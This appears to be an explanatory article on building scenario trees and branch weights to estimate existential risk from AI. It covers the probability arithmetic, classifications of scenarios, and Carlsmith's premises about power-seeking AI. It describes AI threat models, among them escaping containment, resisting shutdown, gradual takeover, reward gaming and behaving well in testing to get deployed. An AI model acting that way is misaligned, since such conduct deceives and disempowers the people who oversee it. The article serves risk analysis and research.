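# Scenario trees and branch weights in models of existential risk from AI

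## What a branching model of catastrophe is

A branching model of catastrophe is a method for estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Researchers studying existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) use it to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or some other loss from which humanity never recovers, within a stated period. The analyst sorts the possible futures into a few routes, breaks each route into steps, and gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each route and adds the results across routes to get the overall probability. Two routes that recur in this literature are misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, and biological misuse, in which people use AI to help turn a disease into a weapon.

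Analysts divide a catastrophe into steps because they have no data on the whole sequence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risks* (2002) that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent, and people cannot learn to manage such risks by trial and error. Nuclear engineers had a milder version of this problem in the 1970s. About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so the risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured", as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put it in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). But the engineers had data on how often pumps and valves fail and how often operators make mistakes, which they could use to estimate how often a whole safety system would fail.

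A route to AI catastrophe offers much less data than a cooling system does. Still, some of its steps lie closer to evidence than its end does: researchers can test what an AI system is able to do today, and nobody can run a test for extinction. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat the construction of causal scenarios and the estimation of their likelihood and severity as two halves of one task. In their view, estimates without scenarios cannot give a comprehensive picture of the risk, and scenarios without estimates cannot help anyone weigh one danger against another. The division into steps also guards against a common slip. Strong evidence for one step, say that an AI system can deceive its users, is not evidence for the steps that follow, a point that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

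### Existential catastrophe and the parts of a tree

Every number in a tree depends on how the analyst defines the disaster at its end. Bostrom's original definition of an existential risk covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted such risks with "endurable" ones, such as a conventional world war, from which humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. One such loss is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over the direction of civilization. "Catastrophe" alone means a very large harm from which humanity may still recover. Studies set different thresholds for a catastrophe, so a figure means little unless its threshold is stated.

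*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, surveys possible definitions and finds extinction alone unsuitable. Humanity must die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship could be about as bad as extinction even if most people lived on. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk* addresses the first problem with the phrase "premature extinction". Permanence is harder to handle, because someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last. If the definition depends on the value actually lost, that person could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred. An analyst can still estimate the probability of permanence and make it a separate step in the tree.

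An analyst builds the tree to estimate the probability of one outcome, called the top event. The term comes from engineering. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues warned in the NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific makes it too narrow. "AI turns out badly" would be too general, and "a virus escapes from one named laboratory in 2031" would be too specific.

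A node is a point in the tree where the analyst answers a question with a probability. A branch is a path, or a family of paths, through the tree, and the branch weight is the probability that the future lies in that branch. Most of the probabilities at the nodes are conditional, written P(A | B), which means the probability of A given that B has happened.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forward to the possible outcomes. In a reactor, the initiating event might be a burst cooling pipe. At the first node, the emergency cooling system works or fails. If it fails, the core melts, and at the next node the containment building either holds long enough to trap most of the radioactivity or does not. Each path through the tree leads to its own outcome.

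A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes through logic gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a plant that loses all its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail, which is an AND gate. A closed valve needs an OR gate, because a hardware fault, a human error or a test could each close it. If two independent faults each have a probability of 1 in 100, an AND gate gives 1 in 10,000 and an OR gate gives just under 2 in 100. The estimated probability of failure therefore falls as safeguards are added and rises as causes are added.

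According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the *Reactor Safety Study* was the first large-scale application of fault trees and event trees to catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study's team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used event trees to map thousands of accident paths and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, which analysts could later compare with the record of real accidents.

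Models of existential risk from AI can combine features of fault trees and event trees. An OR gate at the top joins the routes to catastrophe, since any one of them would be enough, and each route runs forward through a series of steps that must all occur.

### Multiplying along a branch

The chain rule gives the probability that every step in a branch occurs. For three steps it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

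Longer chains follow the same pattern, with each factor conditional on everything before it. This rule holds even when the steps depend on one another. Multiplying unconditional probabilities is valid only if the steps are independent, and can otherwise give a badly wrong result. Vesely and colleagues show this with two cards drawn from a standard pack. The chance that the pair includes an ace is 0.149, as is the chance that it includes a king. The product is 0.022, but the true chance of drawing an ace and a king is 0.012, because an ace takes up one of only two places. In a chain about AI, the error may well run in the opposite direction. An AI system that seeks power against its operators is probably harder to contain than AI systems in general, so an analyst who used a containment figure for AI systems in general would underestimate the probability of catastrophe.

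The table below applies the chain rule to two branches. All its probabilities are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. The misalignment branch is a loose, much shorter version of the premises that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out for power-seeking AI.

| Branch | Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Developers build capable autonomous AI | 0.8 | 80% |
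| | The AI seeks power against its operators | 0.3 | 24% |
| | The operators fail to contain it | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| | The loss of control is permanent | 0.5 | **2.4%** |
| Biological misuse | Someone attempts a large AI-assisted attack | 0.1 | 10% |
| | The attack succeeds | 0.2 | 2% |
| | The disease spreads worldwide | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| | The result is existential | 0.01 | **0.002%** |

The last factor in each branch is the probability that a catastrophe becomes existential. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat this step separately, multiplying the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe by the probability of an existential outcome given that catastrophe. The second probability needs its own argument. Human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone arguing for extinction has to explain why nobody would survive, and anyone arguing for irreversible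 collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. A pandemic could kill a large part of humanity without causing either outcome, which is why the invented factor for the biological branch is only 0.01. A lasting loss of control to AI is already a form of disempowerment, so the factor for that branch is a judgment about whether people could regain control.

Before this step, the misalignment branch is 24 times as probable as the biological branch (4.8% against 0.2%); after it, 1,200 times as probable. Two analysts could agree about everything up to the worldwide epidemic and still differ a hundredfold on existential risk from the biological branch if one put the last factor at 0.01 and the other at 0.0001.

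### Adding across branches

The law of total probability combines the branches. If B1, B2 and so on up to Bn between them cover every possible future, and no future falls under more than one of them, then the probability of the top event E is:

P(E) = P(E | B1) × P(B1) + P(E | B2) × P(B2) + … + P(E | Bn) × P(Bn)

Each term in the formula is a branch's weight multiplied by the probability of the top event within that branch. The formula works only if the branches are mutually exclusive, so that no future is counted twice, and exhaustive, so that no future is missing.

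The invented misalignment branch shows how easy it is to overlook the second condition. Its four nodes divide the future into five cases. Developers never build capable autonomous AI (20%); they build it and it does not seek power (56%); it seeks power and the operators contain it (19.2%); it escapes containment but people later regain control (2.4%); or the loss of control is permanent (2.4%). The weights add up to 100%, as they should, but reading 2.4% as the total risk from autonomous AI assumes that each of the first four cases has no chance of ending in existential catastrophe.

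That assumption is hard to defend. People might hand over one decision after another to obedient and useful AI systems until no institution could take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki count this gradual, permanent disempowerment among the existential outcomes that need no prior catastrophe, and they insist that an analyst who leaves the term out must openly set its probability to zero. If the chance of such an outcome were 5% (another invented figure) in the case where AI exists and does not seek power, it would add 0.56 × 0.05, or 2.8 percentage points, which is more than the entire original branch.

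Other fields that use weighted trees have the same problem. Seismologists use "logic trees" to combine rival models of earthquake hazard, and the weights at each branching must sum to one. *Logic-trees*, part of the documentation for the earthquake-modelling software OpenQuake, says it is relatively easy to accept that the branches are mutually exclusive, but that treating them as exhaustive presumes a comprehensive knowledge that modellers cannot take for granted. Bommer and Scherbaum, who examined the pitfalls of such trees, questioned whether branches meet both requirements in practice. The NRC conceded in 1975 that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence. It thought a significant omission unlikely, with good reason, because a large release of radioactivity could occur only if the fuel melted, and engineers understood what makes fuel melt.

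Jackson and colleagues argue that the failure modes of general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings cannot be specified and bounded in advance, as those of reactors and aircraft can. A scenario tree for AI may therefore miss some dangers. One partial remedy is a catch-all branch for dangers nobody has thought of, which Bostrom included in his 2002 list of extinction scenarios. This branch makes the tree formally complete, but its weight is still a guess.

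Overlap causes the opposite error. Vesely and colleagues explain it with a single die. The probability of throwing a 2 is 1/6 and the probability of an even number is 1/2, but the probability of throwing a 2 or an even number is 1/2 and not 2/3, because 2 is an even number and simple addition counts it twice. The general rule subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Branches of AI risk can overlap in this way. A misaligned AI system that designed a pathogen and persuaded someone to release it would belong in both of the branches above, unless the analyst had defined them so that such a case fell in only one.

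The overlap matters more when the branches are large. The sum of their probabilities is never too low, and it is nearly right when the probabilities are small. Vesely and colleagues put the error at no more than about 10% when each event has a probability below 0.1. In the invented example, the combined figure must lie between 2.4% and 2.402%, so the overlap makes no practical difference. But with branches of 30% and 20%, the total would be 50% if the two never occurred together, 44% if they were independent, and only 30% if the smaller never occurred without the larger. An analyst can subtract an estimate of the overlap or redraw the branches so that each future belongs to whichever cause first makes the loss permanent.

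### Degrees of belief, horizons and definitions

The formulas are the same for reactors and AI, but the probabilities in them mean different things. Vesely and colleagues define a probability as a relative frequency, the share of trials in which an outcome occurs, in the limit of many trials. Nobody can repeat the present century, so the 2.4% in the example is instead a degree of belief, or how strongly the analyst expects the outcome given what the analyst knows. Touzet and colleagues describe the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from incomplete knowledge. Data are scarce, outsiders have limited access to the systems, and developers cannot fully explain how their systems work internally.

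Bostrom defines the probability of a risk as the "best current subjective estimate". His example is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people had to decide using the knowledge they had, which left some chance of disaster. A degree of belief can therefore be reasonable when someone holds it and later fall to zero. Betting odds cannot replace subjective estimates of extinction risk, because nobody who bet on extinction could collect.

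Probabilities calculated from a tree can look more certain than they are, even for reactors. According to the NRC history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), limited data made the 1975 calculations uncertain, but the team presented its very low accident probabilities with an assurance that hid this. There is far less data on most nodes in a tree about AI than on a pump or a valve.

Two estimates are comparable only if they use the same time horizon and the same definition of the outcome. The NRC's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year is equivalent to 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 2.5% over 25 years and 9.5% over a century. The definition can matter even more. In the invented biological branch, an analyst who reports the risk of a worldwide epidemic gives 0.2%, and one who reports the risk of an existential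 catastrophe gives 0.002%, though they agree on every step. Sienicki and Sienicki add that estimates conditional on different events cannot be combined directly. A forecaster who shares the beliefs in the table would put the existential risk from misalignment at 2.4% unconditionally, and at 3% conditional on developers building capable autonomous AI.

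## How scenarios are chosen and divided into branches

Analysts must choose a tree's branches before they can weight them. They usually begin with scenarios that others have already described, so a route to catastrophe that nobody has written about is unlikely to get its own branch.

### Collecting the scenarios

In *Solving the Right Problem*, the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute set out their plan for a systematic review of this literature. They looked for documents that develop a threat model, an account of how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. They excluded documents that only cite other people's threat models, and those that discuss remedies but take a threat model for granted. They registered their protocol in advance and drew their first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making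 AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also asked researchers in the field to suggest missing documents, including blog posts and book chapters.

RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported in 2026 that the team screened 3,184 documents and kept 58. Each of the 58 describes at least one complete path to human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization or an entrenched dystopia. The team identified 95 scenarios in these documents and sorted them into eight categories and three broader groups.

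| Group | Categories | Scenarios, according to RBC-Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| AI gradually takes control of the future | One uncontrolled system; several independent systems; a coordinated group of systems; a gradual handover by people | 60 |
| A few people hold the power | AI-backed totalitarian rule; economic inequality as AI displaces workers | 1 |
| AI makes people more destructive | Lethal inventions; automated war | 3 |

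The counts in the last column add up to 64, which leaves 31 of the 95 scenarios without a group. One count also looks impossible, since a group with two categories should contain at least two scenarios. The counts are therefore too unreliable to show how the literature divides among the groups.

Even correct counts of scenarios could not serve as branch weights because, as the reviewers warned, the number of scenarios in a category is no guide to its probability. If sixty takeover scenarios had a probability of 0.05% each and none overlapped, their combined probability would be 3%, which a single scenario of totalitarian rule could match. The number of scenarios on a subject depends on how many people write about it and how finely they divide it. The Alignment Forum attracts researchers who worry about misaligned AI, so a search that starts there will probably find many versions of an AI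 takeover. Researchers who study biological weapons have good reason not to publish a complete path to a global pandemic, and the review accepted only complete paths.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* raises a similar objection to tallying the arguments on each side. By some counts, researchers hold as many as five partly overlapping views of the problem, each focused on different threat models. Their arguments often rest on incompatible concepts, so a tally would mean little.

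Earlier collections had narrower aims. *Threat Model Literature Review* covers only misaligned AI, and its authors judged each threat model by how well it helped them to choose alignment research projects. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, whose survey *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarizes, asked specialists in AI safety and governance to compare several ways in which AI could go wrong. Three of these show how much the word "misalignment" can cover:

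- AI passes quickly from human-level to vastly superhuman ability, leaving one or a few systems with goals that nobody has tested.
- Many AI systems behave well because good behavior keeps them in use, then pursue their real goals when a crisis weakens human control.
- AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or votes, at the expense of what people actually wanted.

An analyst could put all three cases in one branch, but each would need different nodes. For example, containment matters a great deal in the first case but hardly at all in the third, where nobody is trying to contain anything.

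The 2026 review also gives a sequence of events for each family of scenarios, which lets experts judge one stage at a time. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, one of the reviewers, expects this to help people notice the first signs of a threat. The reviewers acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive, so a tree based on it still needs a catch-all branch. In experiments, people tend to give such branches too little weight.

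### Modal scenarios

Some forecasters write out one storyline in detail instead of listing many. If it is the one they judge most likely, it is called a modal scenario, after the mode, the most probable value in a distribution. The best-known example in this field is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research until, during 2027, they far surpass human researchers. Evidence then emerges that the newest system is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and AI eventually wipes out humanity with a bioweapon, which is also one of the five scenarios in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* In the other, the company slows down and builds safer systems, and a small group of people ends up with extraordinary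 power.

The authors later explained that when they published the scenario, 2027 was their modal year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the single year they thought most likely. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The authors' median years, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later, and they have revised their forecasts since. The title is easy to misread as a prediction that all this will happen in 2027.

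The mode and the median differ because the distribution is lopsided. For someone forecasting in early 2025, AGI could arrive at most about two years before 2027, but it could arrive decades after 2027 or never. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of 8% to 2025 and 2026 together, 16% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 11% to 2029, 9% to 2030, and 42% to later years or never, with no later year above 9%. The median would fall in 2030. The modal year would be 2027, though the forecaster would think it 84% likely that AGI would not arrive that year.

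A complete storyline is even less probable, because it specifies many details besides a year. The table below starts with a general claim and adds details. The probabilities are again invented.

| Detail added to the story | Probability, given the story so far | Probability of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes permanent control of the world | 0.10 | 10% |
| One system does so, without others | 0.50 | 5% |
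| An American company built it | 0.60 | 3% |
| The company's managers saw warnings and went ahead | 0.40 | 1.2% |
| The system used a pathogen | 0.25 | **0.3%** |

None of the added details is far-fetched, but the final story is about 33 times less probable than the claim at the top. It is also easier to picture, which often makes people think it is more likely. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. They asked another group only about the break in relations. The first group gave the higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

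CNA's commentary seems to break the same rule by arguing that its five scenarios, ordered from the vaguest to the most precise, are also ordered from least to most probable. In the vaguest, a superintelligent AI kills everyone in a way that people cannot imagine. If this meant "in any way at all", it would include the bioweapon scenario and could not be less probable. The ordering makes sense only if it means "in a way that nobody has thought of", which is a separate branch and could well have a lower weight than bioweapons.

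A modal scenario may also be unlike most other possible futures. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, with a probability of 0.6%. The chance of exactly six heads, in any order, is 25%. A storyline that follows the most likely branch at every node resembles the run of ten heads because it leaves out the surprises that almost any real decade contains.

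How an analyst divides scenarios can change which one counts as the most likely. Suppose an analyst gives a misaligned takeover a probability of 6% and splits it into 12 equally likely versions, each with a probability of 0.5%. A single misuse scenario with a probability of 1% would then be the most likely catastrophe listed, even though a misaligned takeover would be six times as likely overall.

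Concrete scenarios are still useful for building a tree. Writing one forces an author to explain how each event leads to the next, and gaps are harder to hide in a story than in a summary. But the weight of the misalignment branch has to include every variant of *AI 2027*'s racing ending, such as those where the company is Chinese, the year is 2034 or the weapon is something other than a pathogen.

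### Dividing by cause

Most classifications separate catastrophes by cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses three main categories: misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm; misalignment, in which AI systems pursue outcomes that conflict with human values; and systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of complex social systems. Sienicki and Sienicki name four initiating mechanisms: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment. They separate these because the safeguards differ. Containment may stop a misaligned system, but misuse can begin with a system that works as its developers intended. Organizational failure may come from fragmented responsibility inside a company, and competitive deployment from several companies that each fear falling behind.

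The division suits a tree well because each cause leads to its own series of questions. But causes can combine. For example, a company that is losing a race might cut short its safety tests and release a misaligned system, which would involve three of the four mechanisms. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this and present their causes as an aid to analysis, without claiming that they are exhaustive or mutually exclusive.

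*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* has a rule for conflict that also works for competition. If a war made more likely by AI is severe enough to cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse, it belongs with the direct causes of existential catastrophe. If it only damages trust and cooperation, and so makes some other catastrophe harder to prevent, it counts as a risk factor. An analyst can represent a risk factor as an earlier node that changes the probabilities further along a branch. Suppose that the chance of an intense race between AI developers is 60%, and that a misaligned AI takes over with a probability of 5% if there is a race and 2% if there is not. The risk from misalignment is then:

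0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038, or 3.8%

The race already accounts for 3 of those 3.8 percentage points. An analyst who added a separate 3% "competition" branch for the same takeovers would count those 3 points twice and get 6.8%.

### Dividing by endpoint

The endpoints in Sienicki and Sienicki's framework are human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. Dividing scenarios by endpoint makes the severity of the harm clear, but it is less useful for identifying the steps that lead there, because misalignment and misuse could each lead to any of the three.

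Endpoints overlap as well. Sienicki and Sienicki define the loss of human agency broadly enough for it to coincide with extinction, and a civilization could collapse for good while its survivors also lost all influence over their future. They therefore define an existential outcome as the union of the three events, meaning that at least one of them occurs. Suppose that extinction has a probability of 1%, permanent loss of civilizational capacity 1.5% and permanent loss of agency 4%, and that extinction always involves the other two losses. The three figures add up to 6.5%, which is too high. To avoid counting any future twice, an analyst can take the endpoints in order:

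- Extinction accounts for 1%.
- Collapse without extinction accounts for 0.5%.
- Disempowerment with neither of the others accounts for 2.7%, if people also lose their agency in 0.3 points' worth of the collapses.

The total is 4.2%. For the same reason, multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint would not give the chance of avoiding all three.

The same authors' split between existential outcomes that pass through a civilization-scale catastrophe and those that do not can be written as a formula. If E is an existential outcome and C is such a catastrophe, then:

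P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The first term equals P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints given that the catastrophe happens. A pandemic that ends in extinction belongs in the first term, and a slow, peaceful loss of control belongs in the second. This is the only division discussed here that is mutually exclusive and exhaustive by logic alone, since C either happens or does not.

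Its two terms still depend on where the analyst sets the threshold for a catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is a billion deaths, P(C) is 4%, Q is 0.9, and the risk without a catastrophe is 2.1%. The terms are then 0.4% and 2.1%, for a total of 2.5%. If the analyst lowers the threshold to 100 million deaths, P(C) might rise to 10% and Q to 0.95, because smaller catastrophes are easier to survive. The first term then rises to 0.5%, and the second falls to 2.0% because more takeovers now count as catastrophes. The total is still 2.5%. The threshold should change only how the risk is divided between the terms, so if the total changes too, the analyst has made a mistake.

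The first term also requires only that the two events occur in the same future. A pandemic might kill a billion people while governments, for unrelated reasons, permanently hand their authority to AI. That future counts as "E and C" even though the pandemic did not cause the loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for a separate causal account before anyone describes an outcome as the result of a catastrophe.

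### Dividing by tempo

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI by how they unfold. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up and reinforce one another. In an accumulative scenario, AI might weaken the economy, political institutions and public trust over many years, until society is so fragile that a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps the steps of each.

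How quickly a catastrophe unfolds affects which evidence and safeguards are relevant. An emergency shutdown might stop an abrupt takeover, but in a gradual decline there may be no single moment when anyone would think of using it. A tree that consists only of takeover steps will probably leave out accumulative risk, because none of the individual harms that add up to it looks existential.

Dividing scenarios by tempo, into decisive and accumulative risks, is different from Sienicki and Sienicki's division by whether the path passes through a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends in a collapse, so it passes through a catastrophe. A superintelligent system might take control abruptly without killing many people, which would be decisive but would fall in the term without a catastrophe. An analyst who treated the two divisions as interchangeable would misclassify both cases.

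*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes Kasirzadeh's account and a related one by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose their influence. That assumption should have its own node in a tree, because AI development depends on investment, electricity and chip factories, which a society with a failing economy and failing institutions might not be able to supply. The objection doesn't show that any of these scenarios has zero probability, but it has more force against Kasirzadeh's, in which society itself becomes fragile, than against one in which people lose influence while the economy flourishes.

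There is also no natural boundary between a gradual and a sudden loss of control. Governments might hand over some of their powers to AI over 30 years, and an AI system might then seize the rest in a week. This could count as either, so the analyst has to choose a rule, such as classifying each scenario by how long people had to respond after the danger became clear.

Combining all three divisions would give 24 combinations of four causes, three endpoints and two tempos, each of which would need a weight, and there is little evidence for most of them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) met a related problem when they combined existing lists of AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. Classifications by cause and by type of hazard did not map onto each other and were hard to unify, so the team kept two separate schemes and gave each risk a place in both. That works for a database, where an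 entry can appear under several headings, but not for a tree whose branch weights are to be added together. The simplest solution is probably to use cause for the main branches and add endpoint and tempo at later nodes where the analyst needs them.

### When one future fits two branches

When the boundary between causes is unclear, one scenario can fall under two of them, as when a misaligned AI system kills people with a pathogen. Suppose that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in 4% of futures, and that it does so with a pathogen in a quarter of those, or 1% of all futures. Suppose also that pathogens made with the help of AI cause an existential catastrophe in 1.5% of futures, which includes the same 1% and another 0.5% in which people planned the attack.

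A specialist in misalignment would report 4% and a specialist in biological risk would report 1.5%. Both figures would be right, but adding them to get 5.5% would count the shared 1% twice. The table shows how the result changes with different boundaries.

| Rule for the shared case | Misalignment branch | Biological branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule: both branches include it | 4% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
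| Divide by who decided to attack | 4% | 0.5% | **4.5%** |
| Divide by the weapon | 3% | 1.5% | **4.5%** |
| Each specialist leaves it to the other | 3% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

The two middle rows give the correct total. The last row shows the opposite error, where the tree leaves out the shared case. This can happen when the misalignment specialist regards every pathogen as a biosecurity problem and the biosecurity specialist considers only human attackers.

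The choice between the two valid rules depends on the purpose. A government deciding how much vaccine capacity to build would want all the scenarios involving pathogens in one branch, and a company deciding whether to train a model would want all the scenarios involving misaligned systems in one branch. The biological branch is three times as large under one rule as under the other, so two studies could give different figures for "biological risk from AI" even if they agree on how likely each scenario is.

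The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* counts a catastrophe as misuse if human decisions are the main cause, and excludes cases in which AI clearly and directly acts against its operators' decisions. Under that rule, the bioweapon in *AI 2027* belongs to misalignment. The rule is less clear about a misaligned system that persuades a stranger to release the pathogen, since a person makes the final decision but might never have made it without the AI. An analyst can settle such cases by first asking whether a misaligned system was necessary for the catastrophe, and considering misuse only if the answer is no. This case then goes to misalignment and cannot also appear under misuse. The analyst must apply the same rule to every number in the biological branch. For example, an estimate of how often someone attempts an attack must leave out attempts that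 a misaligned system instigated.

When many categories overlap, adding their probabilities can give a meaningless total. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 categories of AI risk. They judged that, if current trends continue, 18 of the 24 are each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable harm. That threshold is far below an existential catastrophe. Adding the 18 probabilities would give more than 180%, which is impossible. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be little more than 10%. The researchers said that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact,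 and advised against combining the figures into a single number.

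## The chain of premises for misaligned, power-seeking AI

The standard chain for the misalignment branch comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who set out six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each a probability. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that was examining its beliefs about AI. He hoped critics would use the probabilities to show exactly where they disagreed with him. Other researchers have since used his premises as a reference point. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to his.

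Carlsmith estimated the risk up to 2070, a date he and many of his readers could expect to live to see. The argument would work with any other date, but the probabilities would change.

### The systems the argument is about

The premises concern AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
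- Agentic planning: the system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

Carlsmith uses the term APS systems for AI systems that have advanced capabilities, plan agentically and are strategically aware. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans its moves, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. Writing a business plan on request does not by itself make a language model an agentic planner, since the model may not use the plan to choose its own actions. The capability threshold is lower than AGI, and several smaller systems working together could meet it. This lower threshold makes the first premise easier to satisfy but the fifth harder, because some systems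 that meet it may not be very dangerous.

A system can be misaligned without threatening humanity's future. In Carlsmith's example, a flaw in the objectives of an AI system that manages an electrical grid leads it to supply only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but people could switch the system off. The system would be much more dangerous if it also tried to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, perhaps by hacking into other computers or resisting removal from the grid.

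The argument depends on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, so an APS system with flawed objectives will usually have a reason to seek them. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment. The agents learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. This is weak evidence about more advanced systems, because the environment was very simple and nobody tried to discourage the behavior.

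Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to support the instrumental convergence hypothesis with mathematical theorems. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that such theorems do not establish the version the argument needs. Carlsmith himself treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. For instance, training might produce systems that never consider seizing power, even if their objectives are flawed in other ways.

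### The six premises and their probabilities

The table gives Carlsmith's original probabilities. Each assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
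| 4. Because of flawed objectives, some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars). | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | **5.1%** |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. His numbers through the fourth premise imply a 13.5% chance of at least a trillion dollars of damage, so most of these disasters would stop short of permanent disempowerment.

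Carlsmith combined his own judgment with existing forecasts to assign the first premise a probability of 65%. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra put the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 above 65%. In 2017, experts' median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the question. Carlsmith's estimate now looks low, given how far AI has advanced since 2021.

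The second premise uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Companies might likewise build APS systems because the cheapest training methods produce them. But Carlsmith gave the premise 80% mainly because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for much of the work people want AI to do, such as running a company or a research program. The remaining 20% mostly covers the chance that collections of specialized tools could do this work without amounting to an APS system. Carlsmith thought that people had a poor record of predicting which humanlike abilities a task would require.

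The third premise is a comparison, so it could be true even if safe systems were possible to build. Carlsmith describes two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one case, an AI system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Or the reward may be right, but the system may learn a different objective that happened to earn it. If a green arrow marked the exit of every maze in training, a system might learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. Testing may not reveal such a problem, because a strategically aware system could behave well to get deployed.

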